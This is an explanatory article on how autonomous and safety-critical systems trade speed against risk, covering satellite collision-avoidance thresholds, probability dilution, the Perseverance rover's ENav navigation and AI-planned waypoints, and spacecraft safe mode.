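Too many needless alerts can make a system less safe, because pilots may stop following its advice. If they ignored one alert in ten, up to about 10% of the near-collisions the system could have prevented would still happen. That is several times the 1.48% that remained with ACAS X in simulations where pilots followed a standard response model. Similarly, people who work near a robot that keeps stopping for no reason may learn to walk in front of it or switch off its sensors.

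Totals can also hide a problem in one kind of situation. The 2012 version of ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but over a third more when aircraft approached parallel runways. Its model did not include these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose, so the developers added a separate table for them. Developers of a delivery robot could similarly record stops separately for doorways, crossings and open pavement, along with how long each stop lasts and whether someone has to get the robot moving again.

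## Satellites: when to move out of the way

Satellites in low orbit usually pass one another, and pieces of debris, at more than 10 km a second. A collision at that speed can destroy both objects and scatter thousands of fragments, which endanger other satellites for years. An operator can steer a satellite out of the way, but each manoeuvre uses fuel and nearly all close approaches are harmless. Most operators move a satellite only when the probability of collision exceeds a threshold.

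### From warning to manoeuvre

NASA (2026) sets out the usual procedure in its handbook on collision avoidance.

1. The operator sends the satellite's planned path to a US Space Force squadron, which compares it with a catalogue of tracked objects every eight hours. If an object comes inside a set volume around the satellite, the operator gets a warning.
2. The warning gives both objects' predicted positions at closest approach and the uncertainty in each. The uncertainty comes mainly from tracking errors and from changes in the upper atmosphere, which alter drag.
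3. The operator calculates the probability that the two objects will pass closer than their *combined radius*, the sum of their sizes.
4. If the probability is above 1 in 10,000 at the last moment when a manoeuvre is still practical, the operator plans one.
5. The manoeuvre should bring the probability down to about 3 in a million, a factor of roughly 30 below the threshold.
6. Before the satellite moves, the operator submits the new path for screening, in case it leads too close to something else.

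In *The confidence deficit in space*, Oltrogge writes that a manoeuvre uses fuel, may interrupt service, requires a lot of analysis and changes later plans. It also makes the satellite harder for others to predict. Other operators have planned around its old path, and if the new path arrives just too late for one screening, it can take up to 16 hours to get through the next.

An early manoeuvre can be smaller than a late one. Speeding a satellite up by 1 cm/s shifts it about 2.6 km along its orbit after a day, but only about 300 m after three hours. But most warnings fade as new tracking data arrive, so an operator who waits often doesn't have to move the satellite. If a late manoeuvre uses three times as much fuel as an early one, waiting uses less fuel on average when more than two-thirds of warnings fade in time.

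NASA gives no firm rule for when a satellite should move out of the way. *Collision Avoidance Decision Making Based on Risk and Consequence Metrics* (Colombo, Ramírez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes prototype software that compares moving, staying and waiting, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The software also counts the manoeuvres that a decision would force on other operators.

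### The price in a threshold

A threshold is an indifference point, so it implies a failure penalty, much as the alert cost in ACAS X does for aircraft. Suppose a manoeuvre costs m and a collision costs K, and moving reduces the probability of collision from p to r. A risk-neutral operator moves when

(p − r) × K > m.

If moving removes the risk completely, r is zero, and a threshold of p implies that K is m/p. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 therefore implies that a collision is as bad as 10,000 manoeuvres, or about 10,300 after allowing for the 3 in a million risk that remains under NASA's guidance. SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet satellites, uses a threshold of 3 in 10 million, which implies that a collision is as bad as about 3.3 million manoeuvres.

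An operator's threshold depends on what a manoeuvre costs as well as how bad a collision would be, so SpaceX doesn't necessarily consider a collision 330 times as bad. Two operators who both valued a collision at £100 million would choose these two thresholds if a manoeuvre cost one of them £10,000 and the other £30. Thresholds can also reflect how much work an operator can handle, as NASA acknowledges. SpaceNews reported a survey in which operators of satellites in high, geostationary orbits used thresholds ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion.

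The penalty should also cover harm to other operators. NASA suggests that an operator with too many warnings could relax the threshold tenfold for collisions that would produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. This implies that a collision with a lot of debris is ten times as bad, even though the operator probably loses its satellite either way. On those figures, nine-tenths of the penalty is for debris, which mostly threatens other operators' satellites, so an operator that counted only its own loss would move far too rarely.

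### How Starlink affords a stricter threshold

SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator in July that its first-generation satellites had made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, and its second-generation satellites 142,015. Together, they averaged one manoeuvre every 76 seconds. First-generation satellites averaged about 36 manoeuvres each per year, and second-generation satellites about 46. SpaceX also moves satellites when the predicted miss distance is too small, so some of these manoeuvres may have been for risks below the threshold.

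*Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (Turyshev, 2026) reports that SpaceX's satellites made 6,873 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2022. Turyshev warns against using the later rise in manoeuvres to measure crowding in orbit, because the fleet grew and SpaceX began moving satellites at collision risks below its earlier threshold of about 1 in 100,000. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) gives 148,696 manoeuvres for the six months to November 2025, a rate of 36 per satellite per year. The total for the next six months was 39% higher, but the rate per satellite rose only to about 42.

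Automation makes this many manoeuvres feasible. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues explain in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that each Starlink satellite recalculates its position about every ten minutes and checks its path for the next 48 hours against warnings sent from the ground. If it finds a dangerous approach, it changes its own path. The satellites also make small manoeuvres, often daily, to hold their positions, so avoiding a collision may only require adjusting one of these.

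SpaceX also has much more precise positions for its satellites than the standard catalogue provides, which reduces false warnings. An operator that has poorer data and needs staff to review each case could be overwhelmed at the same threshold. Even SpaceX says that its extra manoeuvres "carry considerable cost".

### When worse data make a satellite look safer

For most close approaches, the calculation reduces to two dimensions. If the uncertainty is σ along each axis, the predicted miss is d and the combined radius R is much smaller than σ, the probability of collision is approximately

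p = R²/(2σ²) × exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

As the uncertainty grows, a near miss becomes weaker evidence of safety, which raises the exponential term. But the possible positions also spread over a larger area, so less of the probability falls on the small region where the objects would collide. Beyond a certain point, the spreading has the larger effect, and the calculated collision probability falls. This is called *probability dilution*.

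The table uses a predicted miss of 200 m and a combined radius of 20 m. The last two columns show how often each threshold would trigger a manoeuvre if the objects were actually heading for a direct hit.

| Uncertainty per axis | Probability of collision | Move at 1 in 10,000? | Direct hits caught at 1 in 10,000 | Direct hits caught at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.0035% | No | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
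| 100 m | 0.27% | Yes | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 km | 0.02% | Yes | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5 km | 0.0008% | No | None | 96% |

(The probability in the first row includes a correction, because R is not much smaller than σ there.)

When the uncertainty is 50 m, the satellite stays put because good data show that the objects will almost certainly miss. It also stays put at 5 km, but because the data show almost nothing about whether they will collide. In this example, the collision probability peaks at an uncertainty of about 141 m and falls as the uncertainty grows further.

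The last two columns use a formula from Morris, Hejduk and Newman's *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*. Even when two objects are going to hit, tracking errors usually make the prediction show a miss. The operator moves only if p exceeds the threshold T, which requires exp(−d²/(2σ²)) to be above 2Tσ²/R². For a true direct hit, that exponential is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the share of hits for which the operator doesn't move is 2Tσ²/R². If this exceeds 1, the operator moves for none of them. When σ is 5 km, even a predicted direct hit has a collision probability of only 8 in a million.

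Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that the fault is in treating ignorance as chance, because the estimates of the satellites' paths are random but the paths themselves are not. They prove that whenever someone describes this kind of ignorance with an ordinary probability distribution, there are false statements that will very likely receive a high degree of belief. Here the false statement is that the satellites will miss. With 5 km of uncertainty, the calculated chance of a miss is at least 99.9992% whatever the tracking shows, even when the satellites are going to collide.

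One proposed remedy is to draw a region around each object that contains its true position with a chosen level of confidence, and move the satellite if the regions overlap. This caps the share of real collisions that the operator fails to act on.

One reply is that the low probability may be accurate. Suppose an object could be anywhere in a 10 km square, with every position equally likely. Only about 1 in 80,000 such objects would hit the satellite, so moving every time would take about 80,000 manoeuvres to avoid one collision. Someone who considers a collision as bad as 10,000 manoeuvres should therefore not move the satellite, but they would then miss every collision of this kind. The dispute is about whether to limit needless manoeuvres or missed collisions.

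However, this reply depends on the positions being equally likely. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation implicitly makes a similar assumption, that every possible miss is equally likely before any tracking. They doubt that this matches how often different misses occur, so the calculated probability may not reliably indicate how often collisions happen in the long run.

Morris and colleagues discuss an alternative test in which operators assume a collision is coming and move the satellite unless the data strongly contradict that assumption. If the test may miss only 1 direct hit in 10,000, it requires about eight times as many manoeuvres as NASA's current rule. With 5 km of uncertainty, the satellite would have to move for anything predicted to pass within about 21 km. Hejduk and Snow (2024) complain in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision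 Metric* that many proposed replacements only outline the theory.

### How much risk the usual threshold removes

Morris and colleagues estimated how often the 1 in 10,000 threshold would catch a collision, using tracking data from 2021 to 2024. The averages were 71% for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA-20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. These figures only cover tracked objects. Turyshev cites an estimate of 1.2 million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 cm, most of them too poorly tracked to avoid.

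Oltrogge gives a much lower figure, writing that typical operators may be removing only 7% of their collision risk. Oltrogge is chief scientist of COMSPOC, a company that sells orbit data, and the figure comes from COMSPOC research presented at a conference in Madrid on 8 April 2026. According to SpaceNews' *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk*, it is a modelling result based on current tracking accuracy and a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

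In the same model, a threshold of 1 in a million would remove 75% of the risk. Keeping the old threshold but making tracking ten times as accurate would also remove about 75%, and doing both would remove 92%. The first two figures match because the overlooked share in the formula above depends on Tσ², so dividing the uncertainty by 10 has the same effect as dividing the threshold by 100.

The formula may also explain part of the gap between 7% and the NASA figures. With a combined radius of 20 m, the usual threshold misses every collision once the uncertainty passes 1.4 km. With a radius of 5 m, it does so once the uncertainty passes about 350 m. The threshold could therefore miss a much larger share of collisions for small satellites than for a large one such as Terra. COMSPOC has a commercial interest in the result, and 7% is a single model's estimate. But the usual threshold also seems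 to miss a substantial share of collisions in the NASA figures.

### Data too poor to act on

NASA's August 2026 handbook keeps the probability of collision as the main measure, but tells operators to check the data before acting on it. For example, if tracking covers only a few days and the close approach is further ahead than that, the handbook describes the prediction as an unsuitable basis for a manoeuvre under most conditions, because moving could make the situation worse. If the uncertainty for one object is missing, the operator can't calculate a probability, but other methods may still work.

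In *CA Event Actionability*, Hejduk (2018) describes judging an orbit estimate as a matter of prudence, with a trained analyst looking at the amount, spread and quality of the observations. An autonomous system needs explicit tests to make the same judgment.

A satellite may still be in danger when the data are too poor to justify a manoeuvre. The obvious fallback is to get more tracking while there is still time to move, just as the building site robot could inspect a route before choosing it. In the table, reducing the uncertainty from 5 km to 100 m raises the share of direct hits caught from none to 99.5%. Turyshev therefore recommends concentrating better tracking on the riskiest approaches.

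Understating the uncertainty is dangerous too. SpaceX complains that some operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties, and even physically implausible paths. In the table's example, if the true uncertainty is 100 m but the published data imply 50 m, the calculated probability falls from 0.27% to 0.0035%, and a satellite that should move stays on course.

### Small risks across a fleet

A threshold for each close approach doesn't limit the total risk, just as a limit on each step of a mission doesn't. Suppose a satellite has ten close approaches a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision. None of them reaches NASA's threshold, and the satellite's total risk is only 0.01% a year. But in a fleet of 10,000 such satellites, the chance of at least one collision is 63% a year if the approaches are independent. SpaceX's threshold would require a manoeuvre for all of these approaches,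 which means 100,000 manoeuvres a year to prevent an average of one collision.

Risks below the threshold can add up even for a single spacecraft. Morris and colleagues calculated a total collision probability of about 1% for the Hubble Space Telescope from 2021 to 2024. Hubble can't manoeuvre, but if it could, following NASA's rule would have removed only about a third of that total. (The total rests on the same doubtful assumption about misses as the individual probabilities.)

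Models of future debris can be too optimistic about avoidance manoeuvres. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) assumes that they reduce the rate of satellite break-ups by 99%, which corresponds to a manoeuvre threshold well below NASA's. The paper acknowledges that real manoeuvres are less effective, which would reduce the number of satellites that an orbit can safely hold.

A fleet's safety also depends on its avoidance system continuing to work. *An Orbital House of Cards* estimates that if all satellites stopped manoeuvring, including to hold their orbits, a Starlink satellite would be involved in a potential collision after about six days on average. Treating collision risks as small and separate leaves out the possibility of a software fault that disables thousands of satellites at once.

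### When both satellites steer themselves

Avoiding debris is simpler than avoiding another satellite that can manoeuvre. Suppose two satellites are due to pass 50 m apart, and each climbs 1 km to avoid the other. Either climb would work if the other satellite kept to its old path, but because both climb, they still pass 50 m apart.

NASA and SpaceX have agreed in advance who moves when their satellites might collide. SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA publishes its satellites' planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to them. With some other operators whose satellites cross Starlink's orbits, SpaceX gives the other operator the first chance to move, then acts closer to the encounter if the risk remains.

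Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months covered by SpaceX's July filing. SpaceX's low threshold helps explain this. When one operator acts at a collision risk of 3 in 10 million and the other at 1 in 10,000, the more cautious operator will nearly always want to move first, so it makes most of the maneuvers that keep both safe.

Hejduk and colleagues argue that two automated fleets can't safely resolve close approaches between them unless they share plans quickly. A Starlink satellite in its working orbit typically manoeuvres within about five hours of finalising its plan, but the standard screening can take 16 hours. Making one fleet responsible for avoidance isn't enough, because the other might make a routine manoeuvre at the same time.

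Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that also steer themselves, gave NASA and SpaceX a reason to build a faster system. In *Automating Maneuvers*, Newman and Hejduk describe a shared hub meant to screen a new path in under a minute. For each close approach, an operator can claim responsibility for moving or refuse it, for instance because its satellite has no working thrusters. Both operators can see when neither has responded. Once one claims the manoeuvre, the other should keep to its published path.

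The designers decided against having the hub impose right-of-way rules. Even a natural rule, such as making a satellite that crosses a fleet's orbit give way, has exceptions, and countries are likely to adopt different rules. Unlike a rule, an explicit claim shows that the responsible satellite has noticed the problem and can move, but someone still has to volunteer.

The team planned to test the system from May to December 2024 on close approaches well below the usual danger level, with people watching and able to stop it. In August 2026 NASA still described a fast hub as work in progress in its handbook, and the standard screening still ran every eight hours. NASA therefore asks operators of automated satellites to allow up to 16 hours for screening, to keep to their published plans unless safety requires a change, and to make sure people on the ground can cancel any manoeuvre.

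## Mars rovers: how far and how fast to drive

Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in February 2021, collects rock samples from sites that can be kilometres apart. Radio signals take minutes to arrive, and engineers normally send commands once per Martian day, or *sol* (about 24 hours and 40 minutes), so nobody can steer the rover live. If it gets stuck in sand, nobody can tow it out.

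The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which designed the Mars 2020 rover and operates it for NASA, needed it to be fast. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes a reference mission with 12 km of driving in 85 sols (Martian days), or 141 m per sol. The median for Curiosity, the previous rover, was about 28 m. But the new rover also had to meet a requirement that *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) describes as zero tolerance for mechanical damage or situations the rover can't recover from.

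### How ENav chooses the next metre

Perseverance's driving software, ENav, handles this conflict by putting some dangers in its objective and treating others as limits. Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe its planning cycle:

1. **Height map.** Two cameras measure the distance to points on the ground. ENav sorts the points into a grid and gives each cell their average height.
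2. **Cost map.** On a coarser grid that covers more ground, each cell gets a cost based on its tilt, its roughness and the minimum time needed to cross it. The cost is infinite if the tilt is extreme or human operators have forbidden the area. Ground that the rover hasn't seen yet gets a finite cost.
3. **Candidate paths.** Each path starts with one of 14 turns on the spot (including no turn), followed by one of 11 three-metre arcs and then another. In the published tests, this gave 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each about 6 m long.
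4. **Ranking.** ENav adds up the time each path's manoeuvres take, the cost of the cells it crosses and the estimated cost of getting from its end to the goal.
5. **Clearance check.** Starting with the cheapest path, an algorithm called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation) checks whether the rover can drive it safely.
6. **Driving.** The rover drives only the first metre of the chosen path, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, then takes new pictures and plans again.

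The weights in steps 2 and 4 set the trade-off between speed and risk. A higher weight on roughness makes the rover take longer detours around rough ground, just as a higher failure penalty made the building site robot take the slow route.

ENav also gives unseen ground a cost, which is higher than that of known flat ground and lower than that of a known obstacle. (The 2020 paper has "more than" for both, which must be a slip.) Suppose a metre of flat ground costs 30 and a metre of unseen ground costs 45. ENav will then drive up to 1.5 m over known flat ground to avoid each metre of unseen ground. If unseen ground had an infinite cost, ENav could never plan a route to a goal beyond its map.

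ENav won't take a path that has an infinite cost or fails the clearance check, however much time it would save. At regular intervals along a path, ACE finds the lowest and highest ground that each wheel could be standing on, then uses these heights to calculate the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the rover's belly. If any of these breaks a limit, ENav rejects the path. Otherwise, the path gets an extra cost for coming close to the limits, so time saved can still make up for a smaller safety margin.

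ACE is a worst-case measure that uses no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the rover is to come to harm, unlike the planners that work to a failure limit. But it handles uncertainty sensibly, because more uncertainty never makes its check easier to pass. The rover's wheels slip, so ENav enlarges the area in which each wheel might be, especially on slopes and further along the path. A larger area can include higher or lower ground, which makes the check harder to pass. For a satellite, by contrast, worse data can make the calculated risk smaller.

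A better model of the rover can also let it drive further without more danger. Curiosity's software treats the rover as a disc large enough to contain it whichever way it faces, plus some margin. McHenry and colleagues found that this simplification cut the chance of finding a 100 m path to almost zero where rocks cover 15% of the ground. ACE checks the wheels and belly separately, so the rover can drive over a low rock that passes between its wheels.

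### Checking takes time

On a processor like the rover's, each clearance check takes about 12 milliseconds. A 6 m path needs 24 checks, one every 25 cm. Many paths share their first half, but checking all 1,694 would still take over 22,000 checks and more than three minutes. ENav therefore stops after about 275 checks if it has found a safe path by then, and otherwise keeps checking.

Perseverance plans its next move while still making the current one. If the plan isn't ready in time, the rover must stop and wait, which JPL calls *overthinking*. Stopping loses time and wears the wheels and brakes. Masahiro Ono, who helped develop ENav, told IEEE Spectrum (*Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars*, 2026) that overthinking happens mainly when the rover can't find a safe path quickly, and that on easy ground it can usually keep going.

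Before the landing, simulations predicted that planning would overrun in 20% of cycles on complex terrain, which had steeper slopes or more rocks. The simulated rover also failed to reach its goal, 80 m away, in about 30% of those trials. In these failures, the rover either ran out of time or found no path it was allowed to take, but it never broke a safety limit.

Abcouwer and colleagues tried to reduce the overruns by improving the ranking. They trained a neural network on thousands of simulated height maps to predict which positions ACE would reject at each of eight headings. ENav adds these predictions to its ranking, but ACE still checks every path before the rover drives it. A bad prediction can therefore waste time or make ENav miss a better path, but it can't make ACE accept a path it would otherwise reject.

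The table combines the main results for complex terrain from the two studies. Normally ENav uses up its 275 checks searching for a better path even after finding a safe one. The versions marked "first safe path" stop as soon as they find a safe path.

| Version | Reached goal | Extra distance | Checks per cycle | Cycles that overran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENav | 69.9% | 25.4% | 377 | 20% |
| ENav, first safe path | 69.0% | 22.1% | 216 | 19% |
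| Learned ranking | 72.5% | 20.4% | 283 | 7.1% |
| Learned ranking, first safe path | 69.3% | 19.5% | 90 | 6.5% |
| Same, with more varied paths | 78.8% | 17.6% | 317 | 12.6% |

("Extra distance" is how much longer the route was than a straight line.)

More than half of the fall from 377 checks to 90 comes from stopping at the first safe path, which needs no machine learning. The learned ranking's clearest benefit is fewer overruns. Stopping early barely reduces overruns on its own, because they happen when the paths at the top of the rover's list are all unsafe.

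The first four success rates are too close to tell apart reliably. The last version uses the time it saves to consider a wider choice of paths, and reaches the goal noticeably more often. However, Daftry and colleagues don't report testing those paths without the learned ranking, so it is unclear how much each contributed. When the learned version planned 9 m ahead instead of 6 m, its success rate fell to 59.9%, perhaps because errors in the height map and the effects of slip grow with distance.

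Daftry and colleagues also recreated two stretches of real Martian ground from the rover's pictures. The learned version cut the average number of checks from 284 to 43 on one and from 271 to 28 on the other, with routes of almost the same length. But both stretches counted as easy terrain, and the learned version also stopped at the first safe path. The network itself took only an eighth of a second to run, but on a newer type of computer than the rover's.

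### How much speed the checks cost

Caution slows Perseverance much less than it slowed Curiosity because Perseverance processes images faster. The Curiosity speeds below come from McHenry and colleagues. The Perseverance speeds are averages up to September 2024 from *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025).

| What the rover does as it drives | Curiosity | Perseverance |
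|---|---|---|
| Follows commands without using its cameras | 103 m/h | 109 m/h |
| Also measures its own movement from pictures | 46 m/h | 99 m/h |
| Also detects and avoids hazards | 11 m/h | 92 m/h |

Curiosity needs nearly nine hours to drive 100 m with every check switched on, compared with about one hour when driving blind. For Perseverance, the checks add about ten minutes, because a second computer processes its pictures and it does most of its planning as it drives. Operators who wanted to cover more ground therefore had a strong reason to turn off Curiosity's checks, but they have much less to gain by turning off Perseverance's.

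*Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that the rover had driven over 42.3 km by 11 December 2025.

| Driving mode | Distance | Share | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds its own way around hazards | 31,857 m | 75% | 93 m/h |
| Follows a route from Earth, stops for hazards | 257 m | 0.6% | 91 m/h |
| Follows a route from Earth, ignores its hazard map | 9,911 m | 23% | 82 m/h |

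The rover seems to drive faster when it chooses its own way, but the modes were not used on the same ground. Human drivers take over where ENav can't find a path, and any driving tends to be slow there. The 2024 breakdown of human-directed drives also leaves out 15 of their 88 hours. Without those hours, the average speed of these drives would be about 100 m/h instead of 83, which would make human-directed driving the faster mode.

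JPL also reports that over 90% of the driving has been autonomous. This includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but followed a route from Earth without acting on the map. Such drives made up 15% of the distance in the 2024 figures. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the stronger claim that about 90% of 32.1 km of driving used ENav. The 75% figure is more useful for judging how far to trust the software, because it counts only the driving on which the rover could choose its own way around a hazard.

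On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 m, the most any rover has covered on Mars in one sol, and navigated 403 m of that autonomously. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports that the drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. Its average speed was therefore 94 m/h, which is about usual for the rover, so it set the record by driving for longer. Perseverance has since overtaken Opportunity, an earlier Mars rover, for the longest total distance driven on another world. It reached 45.22 km on 11 October 2026, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

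### Relaxing the limits on the crater rim

When Perseverance landed, ENav could not drive the rover up slopes of more than 16 degrees. JPL had based this limit on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand dunes. The limit hardly mattered on the flat crater floor, where the rover spent its first three years. But for two months, from March to May 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks made autonomous driving impossible, and people had to guide the rover.

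A limit set for the worst ground also applies on firm ground. The engineers raised the maximum tilt after simulations showed that a higher limit would not harm overall performance. That October, the rover drove itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees for the first time.

Slip was harder to predict. At 50% slip, the wheels turn far enough to cover 2 m but the rover advances only 1 m. On a hill called Summerland Trail, the wheels got very little grip, even though the slope was moderate and the ground looked like terrain that earlier drives had crossed easily. The rover's slip limits ended many drives early, even after the team had raised them.

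The engineers then used tables with higher slip limits, above 50%, that still allowed autonomous driving. They also tried driving backwards and across the slope, and moved the route to the north side of the hill, where rocks poked through and the ground might be firmer. These changes eventually got the rover to the top. At another site, slip passed 94%, which means nearly 17 m of wheel travel for each metre of progress, and the science team gave up on the target.

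(Maimone and colleagues date the Summerland climb, on sols 1283 to 1305, to September and October 2025. The year should be 2024. The same paper puts sol 1289 on 4 October 2024, and Townsend and Maimone (2024), in *Remotely Controlled Mobility*, place sol 1296 in October 2024.)

ENav's height map can't show whether gently shaped ground is loose. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the geometric checks and adding a learned estimate of how well the rover can cross each kind of terrain.

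Perseverance measures its movement by tracking features from one picture to the next, a method called *visual odometry*. The method has worked 99.83% of the time over the mission, but it failed 34 times on one 75 m stretch near the top of the rim, where the ground had few features to track. At the average rate, 34 failures would take about 20,000 attempts. The failures stopped the rover on two drives, because without this measurement it could be spinning its wheels in place and digging itself in.

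For the next drive, on sol 1347 (3 December 2024), the engineers switched off the usual protection against these failures and instead required visual odometry to succeed at least once every 20 m. They chose that distance because, according to its mechanical specifications, the rover can free itself even after 20 m of wheel travel without progress. The ground had also proved firm. Failures continued for the first 26 m, until the rover reached ground with more features.

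This is a good way to relax a limit because the new rule was based on how much wheel-spinning the rover could recover from, while the usual rule was triggered by a failed measurement. But the new rule covered only the danger of getting stuck. If the rover had slid sideways 5 cm for every metre driven, it could have been a metre off course before the next successful measurement.

The engineers have become stricter about wear because they now need Perseverance to last longer. They designed it to drive 20 km, but it may have to drive up to 100 km to support a future mission that would bring its samples to Earth. A sudden stop can close a motor's brakes before the motor has slowed down, which damages both, so the team allows each motor five such events during the mission. One steering motor had three within 156 sols. At that rate it would have reached the limit in about another 100 sols, so the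 engineers stopped driving until they had found the cause.

The solution changed settings so that a different fault would stop a struggling motor more gently. As a side effect, that fault began to trip on easy ground after the Summerland climb, and the engineers had to adjust another setting to prevent these needless stops.

### Knowing where it is

Visual odometry measures each movement with a small error, and the errors add up. *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* (2026) quotes Vandi Verma, a JPL roboticist, comparing the rover to someone alone in a desert who gets one phone call a day to ask where they are.

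As the rover's position error grows, the area it can safely use shrinks. Operators mark forbidden areas on a map made from orbit, and the rover has to stay out of them even if it is wrong about its position. Suppose its route runs between two forbidden areas 30 m apart, and its position error grows by 2 m for every 100 m driven. After 200 m, it has to keep 4 m away from each area, which leaves a corridor 22 m wide. After 750 m, it has to keep 15 m away from each, and no corridor is left. The rover then stops and waits for instructions, although it may be on safe ground.

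The Perseverance rover's longest autonomous drive was 699.9 m over three days, and uncertainty about its position kept it from going further, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*.

In February 2026 the rover began finding its own position with a system called Mars Global Localization. The rover takes five pairs of pictures of its surroundings, converts them into a view from above and matches that view to an orbital map stored on board. On 2 February it did this after driving 159 m by itself, and used the result to update its position estimate. A second test two weeks later also succeeded. With these position fixes, the error no longer has to keep growing. In the example above, if each fix were accurate to a metre and the rover took one every 200 m, its error would stay below about 5 m and the corridor would stay open.

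The matching runs on a commercial processor that was installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. It is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers but has no protection against radiation. Engineers found at least 46 faulty bits in its memory. The rover therefore avoids the known faulty parts, runs the calculation at least twice and accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 cm. On 2 February the first run failed and the next two matched.

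Repeating the calculation protects well against random memory faults, but not against a mistake in the matching. If two patches of ground looked alike, both runs could give the same wrong position. A wrong position that the rover treats as certain could be worse than an uncertain one, because the rover would stop keeping its distance from the forbidden areas.

### Routes planned by Claude

Human planners on Earth normally choose the rover's *waypoints*, the series of points it should pass through, and ENav finds a path between them. In December 2025, JPL tried using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to choose waypoints from orbital images. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

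Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. As in the learned ranking, one system proposes a route and a separate one checks it. But the simulation can only include obstacles that are in its terrain model. The best orbital images have a resolution of about 25 cm, so a rock 30 cm across covers roughly one pixel, and the rover still needs to do its own checks between waypoints.

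Both drives succeeded, which shows that the method can work, but two drives are far too few to show how often it would fail.

### Time and energy left unused

Most days, the length of a drive also depends on the schedule. An autonomous drive normally ends when its allotted time runs out, so at 93 m/h, every 20 minutes reserved for something else shortens the drive by about 31 m. For the record drive, the team had the rover start as soon as its motors were warm enough and continue as late as it could before the Sun shone into its cameras.

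A schedule made on Earth has to leave room for activities that run late. Suppose a day has ten independent activities, the duration of each has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the planners allow two standard deviations of extra time for each, or 100 minutes in total. Some activities will finish early when others run late, so two standard deviations for the whole day is only about 32 minutes. The other 68 minutes would be enough to drive more than 100 m, if the rover also had the energy. Adding a margin to each activity is overcautious for the same reason as applying CVaR separately at every step.

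The same applies to energy. If the rover has to stay awake until a fixed time, it keeps using power while it waits after an activity ends early. An onboard planner can avoid this by starting the next activity or letting the rover sleep. Perseverance has used one, called Simple Planner, for all its robotic activities since sol 934, and Verma and colleagues report that onboard planning saves energy and leaves more time for driving and sampling. The rover still needs some energy in reserve, because delays can have a common cause, such as a very cold morning when every motor takes longer to warm up.

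## Spacecraft landings and faults: when to stop and when to carry on

When Perseverance's estimate of its position is too uncertain for it to drive on, it can stop and wait for instructions. Most spacecraft have a similar fallback for serious faults, called *safe mode*. The craft stops its current work, makes sure that it has power and can receive commands, and waits for engineers on Earth. This works well on a long cruise between planets, but stopping to wait during a landing or a flyby may lose the mission.

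### What safe mode protects and what it costs

New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in July 2015, had a typical safe mode, which Rogers and Flanigan describe in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*. Onboard software checked readings from every part of the craft against a set of rules. If it found a serious fault during the cruise, it suspended the planned commands, spun the craft to keep it steady, and pointed the main antenna at Earth. If the craft could not determine where Earth was, it used a sensor to find the Sun and pointed that way instead. Earth always appears close to the Sun from Pluto, so an antenna with a wider beam could still pick up commands.

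Safe mode keeps a fault from getting worse while people work out what happened, but the craft makes no planned observations in the meantime. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, New Horizons overloaded its main computer by compressing old data while saving the flyby commands to permanent memory. The craft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and alerted controllers on Earth. NASA found no hardware or software fault and blamed a timing flaw in the commands.

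*New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the craft lost 30 of the 496 observations planned between the safe mode event and the end of the close approach. These were less valuable than later ones because Pluto was still so far away. I-Connect007's *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby* puts the loss at under 1% of the planned science. Much of the loss was also a human choice, because Alan Stern, who led the mission, suspended all science until 7 July so that the team could focus on preparing the craft for the flyby.

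### Why New Horizons had different rules at Pluto

New Horizons could not slow down or turn back at Pluto. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, and recovering from the July fault took three days. A similar stop on 14 July would have prevented most of the observations the spacecraft had flown nine years to make.

An indifference point shows how far the right response shifts. Suppose that stopping is perfectly safe but loses observations worth v, and that everything else the mission can still deliver is worth W. Carrying on keeps both, but with probability q it destroys the craft and everything is lost. (That is realistic for New Horizons, which would still have 99% of its data on board at the end of the flyby.) The two choices are equally good when

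(1 − q) × (v + W) = W, or q = v / (v + W).

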